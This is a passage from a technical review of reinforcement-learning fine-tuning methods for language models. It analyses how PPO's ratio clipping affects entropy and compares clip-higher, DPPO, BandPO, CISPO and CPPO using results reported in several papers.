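For supervised fine-tuning, *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) reaches the opposite recommendation from the same facts about gradients. It observes that high-entropy positions produce the largest gradients and advises leaving them out, because with little data they dominate training and pull the model away from what it already knew. The difference in setting helps explain the disagreement. The supervised target at such a position is whatever the reference solution contains, even if the model's own choice would have worked equally well, whereas reinforcement learning at least compares the outcomes of the model's own choices. In either setting, the size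 of a gradient does not show whether following it is useful.

The most direct test of whether particular words are indispensable comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities on text the student has written. In *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way and identified the tokens on which it still disagreed with its teacher after training had levelled off. These made up about 18% of the student's output and included formatting marks, digits and connectives such as "So" and "Wait", which overlap with the typical forking tokens.

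They then banned each of 200 candidate tokens in turn by setting its logit to minus infinity at every step. Only seven bans (3.5%) lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by a point or more with statistical significance, and only three (1.5%) did so on IFEval. None of entropy, frequency or remaining disagreement with the teacher predicted which bans would lower accuracy, and every correlation was below 0.07 in absolute value.

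This is suggestive at best for RLVR. All 200 candidates came from the same high-disagreement set, which leaves less variation for entropy to explain. The experiment also banned each token everywhere, whereas a fork is a particular position. A model that cannot write "So" can usually write "Thus" and carry on, so banning a word can be harmless even if the choice made at that position was decisive.

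## How PPO clipping treats rare and common tokens differently

Gradients are largest at uncertain positions, but PPO's clipping rule is also most likely to discard them there. The rule depends on the sign of a token's advantage and on $\rho$, the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled.

| Advantage | $\rho$ below the lower limit | $\rho$ between the limits | $\rho$ above the upper limit |
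|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises the token | Raises the token | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Lowers the token | Lowers the token |

In the four cases where the token keeps its gradient, the gradient is $\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi$, so it scales with the ratio $\rho$. If a rewarded token's probability has halved since sampling, the gradient still pushes it up, but with half the weight it would have at $\rho = 1$. If a penalised token's probability has doubled, the gradient pushes it down with twice the weight it would have at $\rho = 1$.

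When PPO clips a token, it removes only that token's own gradient. Clipping does not move the token's probability ratio back inside the limit, and updates at other positions can move the ratio further outside it.

### When clipping takes effect

Every ratio is 1 on the first gradient step after sampling, so clipping can act only on later steps that use the same batch.

*DAPO* uses batches of 8,192 responses, 16 for each of 512 prompts. It splits each batch into 16 mini-batches and takes one gradient step on each, so each response contributes to a single step. Clipping never affects the first mini-batch, because no update has yet changed the weights. Each update then shifts the probability ratios of tokens in the remaining mini-batches. Jin and colleagues and Park and colleagues also split their batches this way.

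Whether PPO clips a token therefore usually depends on how updates from other responses have already changed its probability, rather than on repeated updates from the token itself. Each token contributes one gradient, and its probability ratio when that gradient is computed determines whether clipping sets the gradient to zero.

### A ceiling that binds only below 0.83

*DAPO* explains the asymmetry with two rewarded tokens and a clipping limit of $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient once its probability exceeds 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 would have to exceed 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never removes its gradient. In general, a rewarded token can exceed the upper limit only if its original probability was below $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.83 here.

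The table extends the example to other probabilities and to the lower limit. The logit columns give how far the token's logit must move, with all other logits fixed, before clipping takes effect.

| Probability when sampled | Upper limit | Logit rise needed | Lower limit | Logit fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
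| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.79 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | Unreachable | 0.72 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 1.19 | Unreachable | 0.79 | 3.26 |

Any token can reach the lower limit, but a common token needs a much larger change in its logit to do so. Small logit changes therefore trigger both limits mainly for rare tokens. If four words have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, any of them can reach the upper limit, but if two words have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, only the rarer one can, and it is sampled just 1% of the time.

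The ceiling slows the growth of rare tokens but doesn't block it permanently, because it applies to a single batch and the next batch starts from the new probability. A token that grew by 20% per batch could go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches. In practice this would take far longer, because the policy rarely samples such a token.

The comparison in *DAPO* also depends on how the change in probability is measured. The probability of a token at 0.9 can grow by at most 11% in relative terms, less than the 20% that the rule allows the rare token. But the common token can rise to 0.999 without reaching the upper limit, which increases its odds against all the alternatives combined from 9 to 999. The rare token's odds can rise by only about a fifth before clipping removes its gradient.

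### Clip-higher in DAPO

In the first GRPO runs for *DAPO*, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. *DAPO* addresses this with clip-higher, which raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.2. A rewarded token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before it loses its gradient.

The developers kept the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push unlikely tokens towards zero probability, which would shrink the range of responses the policy can sample.

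With clip-higher, entropy did not collapse and responses became more varied. In later runs, entropy rose slowly. The developers consider this rise good for performance but warn that too much entropy leads to gibberish and repetition.

They also found that the average probability of the tokens that hit the upper limit stayed below 0.2. The rule exempts every token above 0.83, which partly explains the low average, but an average below 0.2 also shows that most of these tokens were well below that threshold. It does not show how many gradients the rule removed or how much those gradients would have affected training.

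The effect on accuracy was small. The table shows the AIME 2024 results, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, as the developers added each change in turn.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + masking over-length answers | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for long answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + sampling only mixed groups | 50 |

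Clip-higher added two points on a test with 30 problems, though this gain too may depend on the order in which the changes were made. If clip-higher mainly preserves variety, it might have improved pass@k more, but the table does not include pass@k.

### Separating the reward from the two limits

Park and colleagues worked out how clipping changes entropy. Entropy falls when the upper limit removes a gradient, which they call a "clip-high" event. DAPO's similarly named clip-higher setting makes these events rarer, so it raises entropy.

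Their theorem builds on the first-order formula for a single token, in which a draw with advantage $A$ changes entropy by $-\eta A\,\Phi$. $\Phi$ is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. Clipping cancels a draw's contribution, so its effect is the opposite of what the draw would have done. In this notation, the average change at one position is

$$\Delta H \approx \eta\Big(\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}[A\,\Phi]}_{\text{reward}}\;\underbrace{-\;\mathbb{E}\big[|A|\,\Phi\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}\big]}_{\text{lower clip}}\;\underbrace{+\;\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\Phi\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{up}}\big]}_{\text{upper clip}}\Big).$$

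The averages are over draws from the current policy. $\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}$ equals 1 for penalised tokens below the lower limit and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{up}}$ does the same for rewarded tokens above the upper limit. The step size $\eta$ includes a factor for how often the policy reaches the position.

If the clipped tokens are rare, $\Phi$ is negative, so the upper clip lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it. This is because the upper clip blocks updates that reward rare tokens, which would have raised entropy, while the lower clip blocks updates that penalise them, which would have lowered it.

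### Random rewards

Real rewards make the effect of clipping hard to isolate because the reward term usually also lowers entropy. Park and colleagues remove that term by making the reward random. If the advantage is independent of the token and has mean zero, the reward term vanishes because the average of $\Phi$ under the policy is zero. Any systematic first-order change in entropy must then come from clipping.

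Suppose the policy currently gives tokens X, Y and W probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and each draw is equally likely to have an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5. If Y's probability has risen by more than 20% since sampling, clipping removes the gradient from its rewarded draws, and a step of size 1 lowers entropy by 0.006 nats on average ($0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.238$). If W's probability has instead fallen by more than 20%, clipping removes the gradient from its penalised draws, and the same size of step raises entropy by 0.014 nats on average.

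Clipping X would have the opposite effect, because X is common. If X rose from 0.45 to 0.6, the upper clip would raise entropy by 0.020 nats. The signs in the theorem therefore depend on which tokens hit the clipping limits.

To test the theory, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the GSM8K word problems and gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. With both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy fell over three runs. Loosening the upper limit raised entropy compared with this baseline, and loosening the lower limit reduced it. With the upper limit removed and the lower one at 0.2, entropy rose during training. Adding a penalty for diverging from the original model did not change the direction of these effects.

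Entropy also fell under symmetric limits in small Llama and OLMo models, and with other random rewards, including ones drawn from a normal distribution.

Park and colleagues do not explain why the upper clip outweighs the lower one when both limits are 0.2, but two asymmetries in the clipping rule may be the reason. A token's log-probability has to rise by only 0.18 to reach a ratio of 1.2 but fall by 0.22 to reach 0.8, so random drift reaches the upper limit sooner. The gradients that the upper limit removes also have larger weights, because their ratios are above 1.2, while those that the lower limit removes have ratios below 0.8. Setting the upper limit to 0.28 increases the required rise to 0.25, which reverses the first asymmetry.

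Earlier work cited by Park and colleagues found that random rewards clearly improved the benchmark scores of Qwen models but brought little or no benefit to Llama and OLMo models. Park and colleagues suggest that this training may mainly lower entropy, which may in turn change how the models reason. But entropy fell in all three families, so lower entropy isn't enough to improve scores. For scores to improve, the model's favoured answers must also be mostly right, as with rewards for confidence. This may be truer of Qwen on mathematics than of Llama or OLMo.

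### Why concentrated probability determines the sign

Trained language models usually give one token most of the probability, and the sign of each clipping effect depends on this. When that token is dominant enough, its probability cannot rise to the upper clipping limit and is unlikely to fall to the lower one, so the clipped tokens are all rare.

Park and colleagues call this the heavy-head assumption and measured how often it holds. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. Its probability was at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after. In Llama3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K, before any such training, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 66% of positions and at least 0.99 at 50%.

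The proof requires one token to have a very high probability, which the theorem's formula gives as about 0.987 or more for a vocabulary of 150,000. Many positions do not meet this condition, including the forks, where any of several tokens can hit the upper limit.

The proof also assumes that the policy has taken a single step on a single sample and that this sample was the dominant token. Under these assumptions, the plain policy gradient can hardly cause clipping, because with limits of 0.2 the step size times the advantage must exceed 8, and it is at most 0.7 in the three-answer example. For the natural gradient, this product only has to exceed about 0.2, so that version of the proof is more relevant to realistic updates. The split into three terms holds without any of these conditions, which are needed only to determine the signs of the terms.

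As a control, the researchers gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model random weights, which made its next-token distribution close to uniform, and trained it on random rewards. They tightened the clipping limits from 0.2 to 0.02 because tokens almost never reached 0.2. Over 30 passes through the data, entropy varied by less than 0.0001 nats. They conclude that the bias comes from the shape of a trained model's distribution.

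That conclusion is reasonable, but the control is weak evidence for it. A uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy, so small changes to the logits have no first-order effect on entropy, with or without clipping. A more informative control would use a distribution that is spread over several tokens but far from uniform.

### A test with the real optimizer

The theory assumes free logits and plain gradient steps, so Park and colleagues also tested it on a real network with AdamW. They took checkpoints from Qwen2.5-3B training runs with true rewards, applied one ordinary update, and made four copies of the resulting model and optimizer state. The second update used no clipping in one copy, only the lower limit in another, only the upper limit in the third, and both in the fourth. Everything else was identical. They evaluated all four models on the same text, about 397,000 tokens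 over 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch.

| Effect on entropy in one update (thousandths of a nat) | Other limit off | Other limit on |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the lower limit | +0.54 | +0.64 |
| Adding the upper limit | −1.57 | −1.48 |

Both effects have the predicted signs, and the upper limit's effect is more than twice the lower limit's. Using both limits instead of neither lowers entropy by 0.0009 nats. This comparison is stronger evidence than the proof because only the clipping rule differed between the copies, but it covers only the second of the sixteen steps on a batch. Clipping probably has larger effects on later steps, when the ratios have had more time to move away from 1.

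### Removing one limit

Park and colleagues used true rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO's mathematics problems, removing one limit at a time. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation across three runs.

| Limits | Accuracy, mean of 32 samples (%) | pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| No lower limit | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |
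| No upper limit | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |

Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 by five points and left accuracy almost unchanged. Most of the gain came from the AIME contests. On AIME 2024, pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%, an increase of between three and four problems out of 30.

Removing either limit may have made training less reliable. On MATH-500, the standard deviation of pass@32 rose from 1.2 points with both limits to 11.3 without the upper one and 14.4 without the lower one. With only three runs per setting, a spread that large probably means one run did much worse than the other two.

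The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with 15 combinations of lower and upper clipping limits. Entropy varied smoothly over much of this range. Settings with higher entropy tended to have higher pass@32 but showed no clear trend in average accuracy. Entropy exploded at a lower limit of 0.1 for all three upper limits, but not at 0.15. Tightening the lower limit can therefore raise entropy without changing the upper limit, but the useful range may be narrow.

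### Higher, lower, tighter and none

Jin and colleagues compared five settings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four gradient steps per batch. Two of the variants have easily confused names because both refer to the lower limit. Clip-lower loosens it, so a penalised token keeps its gradient until it has lost 28% of its probability. Clip-tighter removes the gradient once the token has lost 12%. The model's entropy before training was 0.37 nats. The performance figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

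| Variant | Lower limit | Upper limit | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Clip-higher | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-lower | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Clip-tighter | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clipping | None | None | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

All the entropy changes have the signs Park and colleagues predict. Clip-lower had the lowest entropy and the lowest pass@64, which also supports DAPO's reason for not loosening the lower limit.

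Entropy ended eight times as high with clip-higher as with no clipping. Loosening the upper clip can't be the only reason clip-higher works, because removing that clip altogether should then preserve at least as much entropy. The lower clip raises entropy, while the upper clip reduces it. Removing all clipping removes both, whereas clip-higher loosens the upper clip and keeps the lower one at full strength. DAPO's decision to leave the lower clip in place is therefore probably a large part of why clip-higher works.

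Another comparison suggests that entropy depends on which rewarded tokens lose their gradients. When Jin and colleagues discarded the gradients of a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages, entropy ended at 0.058 nats, three times the default. PPO's upper limit also discards gradients from rewarded tokens, but mostly from rare ones, which lowers entropy.

Clip-tighter ended with more than twice the default's entropy but had lower accuracy and lower pass@64. The run without clipping matched the default's accuracy and remained stable, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the small number of steps per batch. In the robotics experiments of Schulman and colleagues, by contrast, the unclipped objective failed badly. The results from Jin and colleagues come from single runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

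### A larger effect on programming problems

*Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone et al., 2025) makes the strongest claim for a looser upper clipping limit. Its method selects training problems that resemble the test a model is about to take, then trains the model on them with GRPO. In an ablation with Qwen3-8B on Codeforces programming problems, an upper limit of 0.2 led to a steady fall in entropy and poor test accuracy. At 0.28, entropy rose and accuracy improved greatly. A limit of 0.32 did significantly better still in preliminary runs, but the other experiments used 0.28.

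Hübotter and colleagues call the looser upper limit essential for learning and credit their changes to the training algorithm with part of the rise in pass@k. For Qwen3-8B, pass@8 increased from 40% to 62% on AIME 2025 and from 28% to 43% on CodeElo, another programming benchmark. The selection of training problems also changed, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from the looser limit alone.

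The benefit is much larger than in DAPO's ablation or in the mathematics runs of Jin and colleagues. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen models were already well prepared for contest mathematics. If so, the benefit may be larger here because the models had more left to learn in programming. The evidence comes from one model on one benchmark, so a replication on other programming tasks would help.

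Their explanation of the effect is less convincing. They suggest that the policy keeps more entropy when training rewards correct answers more strongly than it penalises wrong ones. But when Jin and colleagues trained only on non-negative advantages, entropy collapsed further. A looser upper limit helps preserve entropy because the extra positive updates it allows are mostly on rare tokens, so strengthening all positive updates equally would not have the same effect.

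### Why clip-higher is only a partial cure

Entropy also collapses without clipping. Jin and colleagues' unclipped run ended with less than a fifth of its original entropy, and entropy also fell in the one-step runs described earlier, where the clipping limits have no effect. When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit, entropy still fell on GSM8K under true rewards, although the same setting had raised it under random rewards. The reward term evidently outweighed the lower clip's tendency to raise entropy.

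The upper clipping limit worsens entropy collapse but is not its only cause. Clip-higher leaves the effect of the reward mostly unchanged and shifts the balance between two side effects of clipping. Whether this is enough to prevent collapse depends on the model, the data and the number of steps per batch.

The same dependence makes the setting hard to control. More steps per batch worsen entropy collapse under the default limits, but Jin and colleagues found that more steps make entropy rise faster under clip-higher. The rule has no target level for entropy, so entropy can keep rising unchecked, as it did for Petrenko and colleagues' largest model on AppWorld.

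Clip-higher also keeps much of the original asymmetry. With an upper limit of 0.28, a token at 0.01 reaches the clipping limit after a logit rise of 0.25 instead of 0.18. All four words at the fork described above can still lose their gradients. The probability above which a token is exempt falls from 0.83 to 0.78, so the only newly exempt tokens are common ones between those two values.

Raising the limit much further would give rare tokens more room, but it would also weaken the protection against large updates for every token that isn't exempt. The wide spread in Park and colleagues' MATH-500 results suggests that this protection still has some value. A single fixed ratio can't be loose for rare tokens and strict for common ones, which is the reason to try limits that vary with a token's probability.

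## Replacing the fixed ratio limit

Limits that vary with a token's probability need a principle to set them. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, take theirs from the purpose of clipping. Their argument for Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) has three steps:

1. Clipping exists to keep the trained policy close to the policy that generated the samples.
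2. The probability ratio of one sampled token is a poor measure of closeness when the vocabulary is large.
3. The limit should therefore apply to a divergence, which measures how far the whole next-token distribution has moved.

### Why closeness matters

PPO estimates improvement from the old policy's samples, and the estimate gets worse as the new policy moves away. Qi and colleagues measure that movement by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in token probabilities. It equals the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. They prove that the true gain in expected reward is at least

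$$L - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2,$$

where $L$ is the estimated gain, $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward, $T$ is the maximum response length and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation at any position.

This guarantee does not cover realistic settings. $L$ can't exceed $2\xi T D_{\max}$, so the expression is positive only if $D_{\max}$ is below $1/(T-1)$, or about 0.001 for a 1,000-token response. But DPPO allows a divergence of 0.15 or 0.2 at each token. A second bound, which the researchers recommend for long responses, subtracts $4\xi$ times the expected sum of the divergences along the response. $L$ is at most half of that amount, so this bound can never guarantee an improvement. The theory therefore supports limiting divergence, but it doesn't help in choosing the limit.

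### What the ratio misses

The expected value of $|\rho - 1|$ under the old policy is twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies. PPO applies its limit to the value from a single sample, which can be far from this average.

If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio of new to old probability is 100, far outside any usual limit, but the probability has changed by less than 0.001. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual lower limit of 0.8, although the probability has changed by 0.19, about 190 times as much as in the first case.

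Small shifts in probability can still add up over a long response. If the rare token is an error that ruins the whole response, and its probability rises this way at each of 1,000 positions, the chance of at least one such error rises from 1% to 63%. A limit on divergence at each position would allow this increase.

### DPPO's mask and its two-outcome approximation

Like PPO, DPPO never blocks an update that moves a token back towards its sampling probability. For other updates, it removes the gradient if the divergence at that position exceeds a threshold $\delta$.

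Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so the method treats each position as having two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. If the token had probability $p$ when sampled and has probability $q$ now, the total variation and the KL divergence become

$$D_{\text{TV}} = |q - p|, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The thresholds are 0.15 or 0.2 for total variation and 0.05 for KL.

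Both formulas give lower bounds on the true divergence, so the test can miss a large change. For example, the probabilities of four possible first words might change from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The total variation is 0.2, but the test detects no change if the third word is sampled. PPO's ratio would miss the change too. A version of DPPO that tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately would detect it, but that version performed about as well as the two-outcome one, so missing such changes seems to matter little in practice.

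### BandPO's limits for rare and common tokens

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, calculate how far one token's ratio can move before the distribution must leave the trust region. For any new probability of that token, the divergence is smallest when the other tokens keep their relative proportions. They then all change by the same factor, $(1-\rho p)/(1-p)$, which leaves an equation with $\rho$ as the only unknown. For total variation the limits are

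$$\rho = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{p},$$

and for another measure, the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, they are $1 \pm \sqrt{\delta(1-p)/p}$. KL has no closed formula, so the software finds the limits numerically.

The table gives the resulting limits as probabilities. A penalised token loses its gradient when its probability is below the first number in the range, and a rewarded token loses it when its probability is above the second.

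| Probability when sampled | Clip-higher (0.8 to 1.28) | Total variation, $\delta = 0.2$ | KL, $\delta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.0128 | No limit to 0.21 | 0.000025 to 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.128 | No limit to 0.30 | 0.031 to 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 to no limit | 0.70 to no limit | 0.78 to 0.969 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to no limit | 0.79 to no limit | 0.92 to 0.99998 |

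The KL limits allow probability ratios from 0.0025 to 7.8 for a token with probability 0.01, and from 0.87 to 1.08 for a token with probability 0.9.

BandPO and DPPO impose the same limits when they use the same divergence and threshold. Substituting $q = \rho p$ into DPPO's two-outcome KL gives the equation that BandPO solves. Software can therefore avoid the extra computation that Li and colleagues list as a limitation by computing the divergence and comparing it with $\delta$, without solving for the limits.

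The choice of divergence matters most for common tokens. KL limits are stricter than clip-higher for these tokens, but a total-variation limit of $\delta = 0.2$ almost never is. It would allow DPPO's example of a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80, which is a change of 0.19. Qi and colleagues used this threshold for the total-variation version in four of their five large experiments, so its gains there probably came from looser limits on rare tokens rather than better protection of common ones.

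### BandPO and DPPO against clip-higher

Li and colleagues trained four models on mathematics with GRPO and changed only the ratio limits. The table gives average accuracy over AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, where accuracy is the mean of 32 samples. BandPO uses KL with $\delta = 0.05$.

| Model | Accuracy, both limits 0.2 (%) | Accuracy, clip-higher (%) | Accuracy, BandPO (%) | pass@32, clip-higher (%) | pass@32, BandPO (%) |
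|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 58.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 67.5 | 67.9 |

BandPO outperformed clip-higher on every model, usually by a small margin. On the 3B model, BandPO's entropy followed a similar course to clip-higher's and ended near 0.2, compared with 0.02 for ordinary GRPO. Rewarded tokens with probabilities below 0.2 accounted for about a fifth of all clipping under both fixed rules, but almost none under BandPO.

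The stricter limits on common tokens seem to help a little. Loosening them to match clip-higher, with the rest of BandPO unchanged, lowered average accuracy on all four models by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with clip-higher in five set-ups based on Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. In their AIME learning curves, DPPO improved faster and ended higher in all five. In a separate test with a learned reward, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with DPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, compared with 77.1% with GRPO.

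In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and removed the upper limit, the lower limit, or both, only for tokens with sampling probabilities below 0.1. Removing just the upper limit kept entropy high but did not speed up learning much. Removing just the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy then collapsed and performance fell. Removing both worked best. The entropy results are as expected from the four cases, but the speed results are less favourable to clip-higher, which loosens only the upper limit.

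Qi and colleagues also list the tokens that clipping most often affected in a Qwen3-4B run, and argue that many of them, such as "Wait", "Next" and "Since", are important for reasoning. The lists also contain "the", "in" and punctuation marks. Because the lists are not corrected for how often each token occurs, they are weak evidence that clipping disproportionately affects useful words.

### Keeping gradients beyond the limit

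Another approach, CISPO, was introduced with the MiniMax-M1 model in 2025. It keeps every token's gradient but caps the ratio that multiplies it. Qi and colleagues tested caps of 3 and 5. PPO would drop the gradient of a rewarded token whose ratio is 100, but CISPO with a cap of 3 counts it three times as much as that of a token whose probability hasn't changed.

*CE-GPPO* (2025) also keeps gradients from tokens beyond either limit, but gives rewarded and penalised tokens separate weights. Developers can raise entropy by increasing one weight or lower it by increasing the other. *BAPO* (2025) still drops gradients from tokens beyond the limits, but adjusts those limits for each batch. It loosens the upper limit and tightens the lower one until tokens with positive advantages contribute a chosen share of the training objective.

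The table compares these methods with ordinary clipping at 0.2, using the names for the four entropy cases from Hao and colleagues.

| Method | Exploration (rewarded rare tokens) | Suppression (penalised rare tokens) | Exploitation and error-correction (common tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO, total variation 0.2 | Restores most | Restores all | Changes little |
| DPPO or BandPO, KL 0.05 | Restores most | Restores most | Removes some of both |
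| CISPO | Restores all, with capped weight | Restores all | Restores all |
| CE-GPPO | Restores, with its own weight | Restores, with its own weight | Restores any that clipping removed |
| BAPO | Restores some | Removes more | Restores some rewards, removes more penalties |

CISPO restores both exploration, which raises entropy, and suppression, which lowers it, but it gives exploration more weight because exploration tokens have higher ratios. Both of BAPO's adjustments tend to raise entropy as long as the affected tokens are rare.

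### Noise in rare tokens

Numerical errors also distort the ratio most for rare tokens. The software that samples responses and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Qi and colleagues found that the resulting ratios fluctuate widely for rare tokens, while the absolute differences in probability are more stable. They consider this a drawback of ratio limits, because noise alone can trigger clipping.

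But the ratio also multiplies the gradient. If a token has probability 0.0001 in the sampling software and 0.0005 in the training software, the shift is only 0.0004, so DPPO keeps the gradient, and the ratio gives it five times its normal weight even though the policy has not changed. PPO would drop it if the token had a positive advantage. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had probabilities of 0.01 or less. Yang and colleagues had already found that rare tokens' gradients disturb common tokens, and looser limits could make this disturbance worse.

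Capping the ratio is the obvious protection, but the evidence on caps is mixed. In a stability test, capping the weight at 3 made unclipped training collapse sooner, which Qi and colleagues attribute to weaker signals from rare tokens. They still capped it at 5 by default in their large experiments, so those results don't establish that DPPO is stable at that scale without a cap.

The stability test used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 1,460 problems the model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. Without any limit, training collapsed. DPPO stayed stable when it measured divergence from the sampling software's probabilities, but collapsed when it used probabilities the training software had recomputed.

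The most harmful updates in this test were on high-probability tokens. Blocking updates only on penalised tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 prevented the collapse, although these never exceeded about 0.5% of all updates. This is good evidence for limiting penalties on high-probability tokens, but not for limiting divergence instead of the ratio. A fall of at least 0.5 always means a ratio of 0.5 or less, so PPO's lower limit of 0.8 would have blocked the same updates.

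### Objections to hard masks

DPPO's mask switches a token's gradient from full strength to zero at the threshold, and does nothing to bring back a token that has moved too far. Yao and colleagues replace it with a smooth weight. When an update pushes a token further from its sampling probability, they multiply its gradient by

$$1 - \frac{|q-p|}{\delta}.$$

When the update moves the token's probability back toward its old value, the minus sign becomes a plus. With $\delta = 0.2$, a rewarded token whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 keeps half its gradient. At 0.7 the gradient is zero, and at 0.8 it reverses and lowers the token's probability.

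It is unclear whether this reversal ever happened in their experiments. They report $\delta = 12.5$. Since $|q-p|$ can't exceed 1, the formula then gives weights between 0.92 and 1.08, so no gradient changes direction. But 12.5 may instead be the penalty coefficient in their objective, $1/(2\delta)$, which would make $\delta$ equal to 0.04.

Their method matched or beat the best baseline on AIME in all six of their set-ups. DPPO's best threshold was 0.15 at ordinary precision. When both sampling and training used 8-bit numbers, its best threshold was 0.6, and it performed about as well as the smooth method. Training with no limits also worked well in some set-ups, but performance dropped in three of the six. On Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy fell from 25% to 17%.

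### Objections to uniform thresholds

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object to using the same threshold at every position, because a change early in a response affects every token after it. They do not object to hard masks, and found that a smooth version of their own mask did no better than a hard one.

CPPO raises the threshold gradually from $\delta$ at the first token to $1.25\delta$ at the last. It also gives each response a running budget, which addresses small shifts that add up over a long response. With a budget of 0.015 per token, and ignoring the gradual rise, the first 100 tokens may shift by a total of 1.5. If they have shifted by 1.6, the threshold for the next token falls from 0.15 to 0.05.

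The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, with 16 samples per problem. Mao and colleagues trained all the models on DAPO's mathematics problems and matched the thresholds of DPPO and CPPO.

| Model | Clip-higher (%) | CISPO (%) | DPPO (%) | CPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.0 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
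| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 38.2 | Collapsed | 49.2 | 54.8 |

DPPO beat clip-higher on every model, by 0.3 to 11 points. CISPO did slightly better than DPPO on the three smaller models but collapsed on the largest, which suggests that limits help more by keeping training stable than by raising accuracy in stable runs. The three contests have 90 problems in total, so a gap of one point is about one problem. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on these same problems, which inflates every method's score and hides any later decline.

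CPPO's advantage seems to depend on where its limits are strict. Performance fell when the researchers shuffled the position-dependent thresholds within each response.

None of these comparisons is independent, because each team ran the rival methods itself. The papers by Yao and by Mao also share authors with DPPO. Mao and colleagues' results for CISPO and DPPO are perhaps the most useful, because the team was promoting neither method and CISPO's lead on the smaller models goes against a co-author's earlier work. BandPO's tests did not include DPPO, but if both used KL limits with the same threshold, any difference between them would have to come from other parts of the training set-up.

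## Reweighting tokens and steering entropy directly

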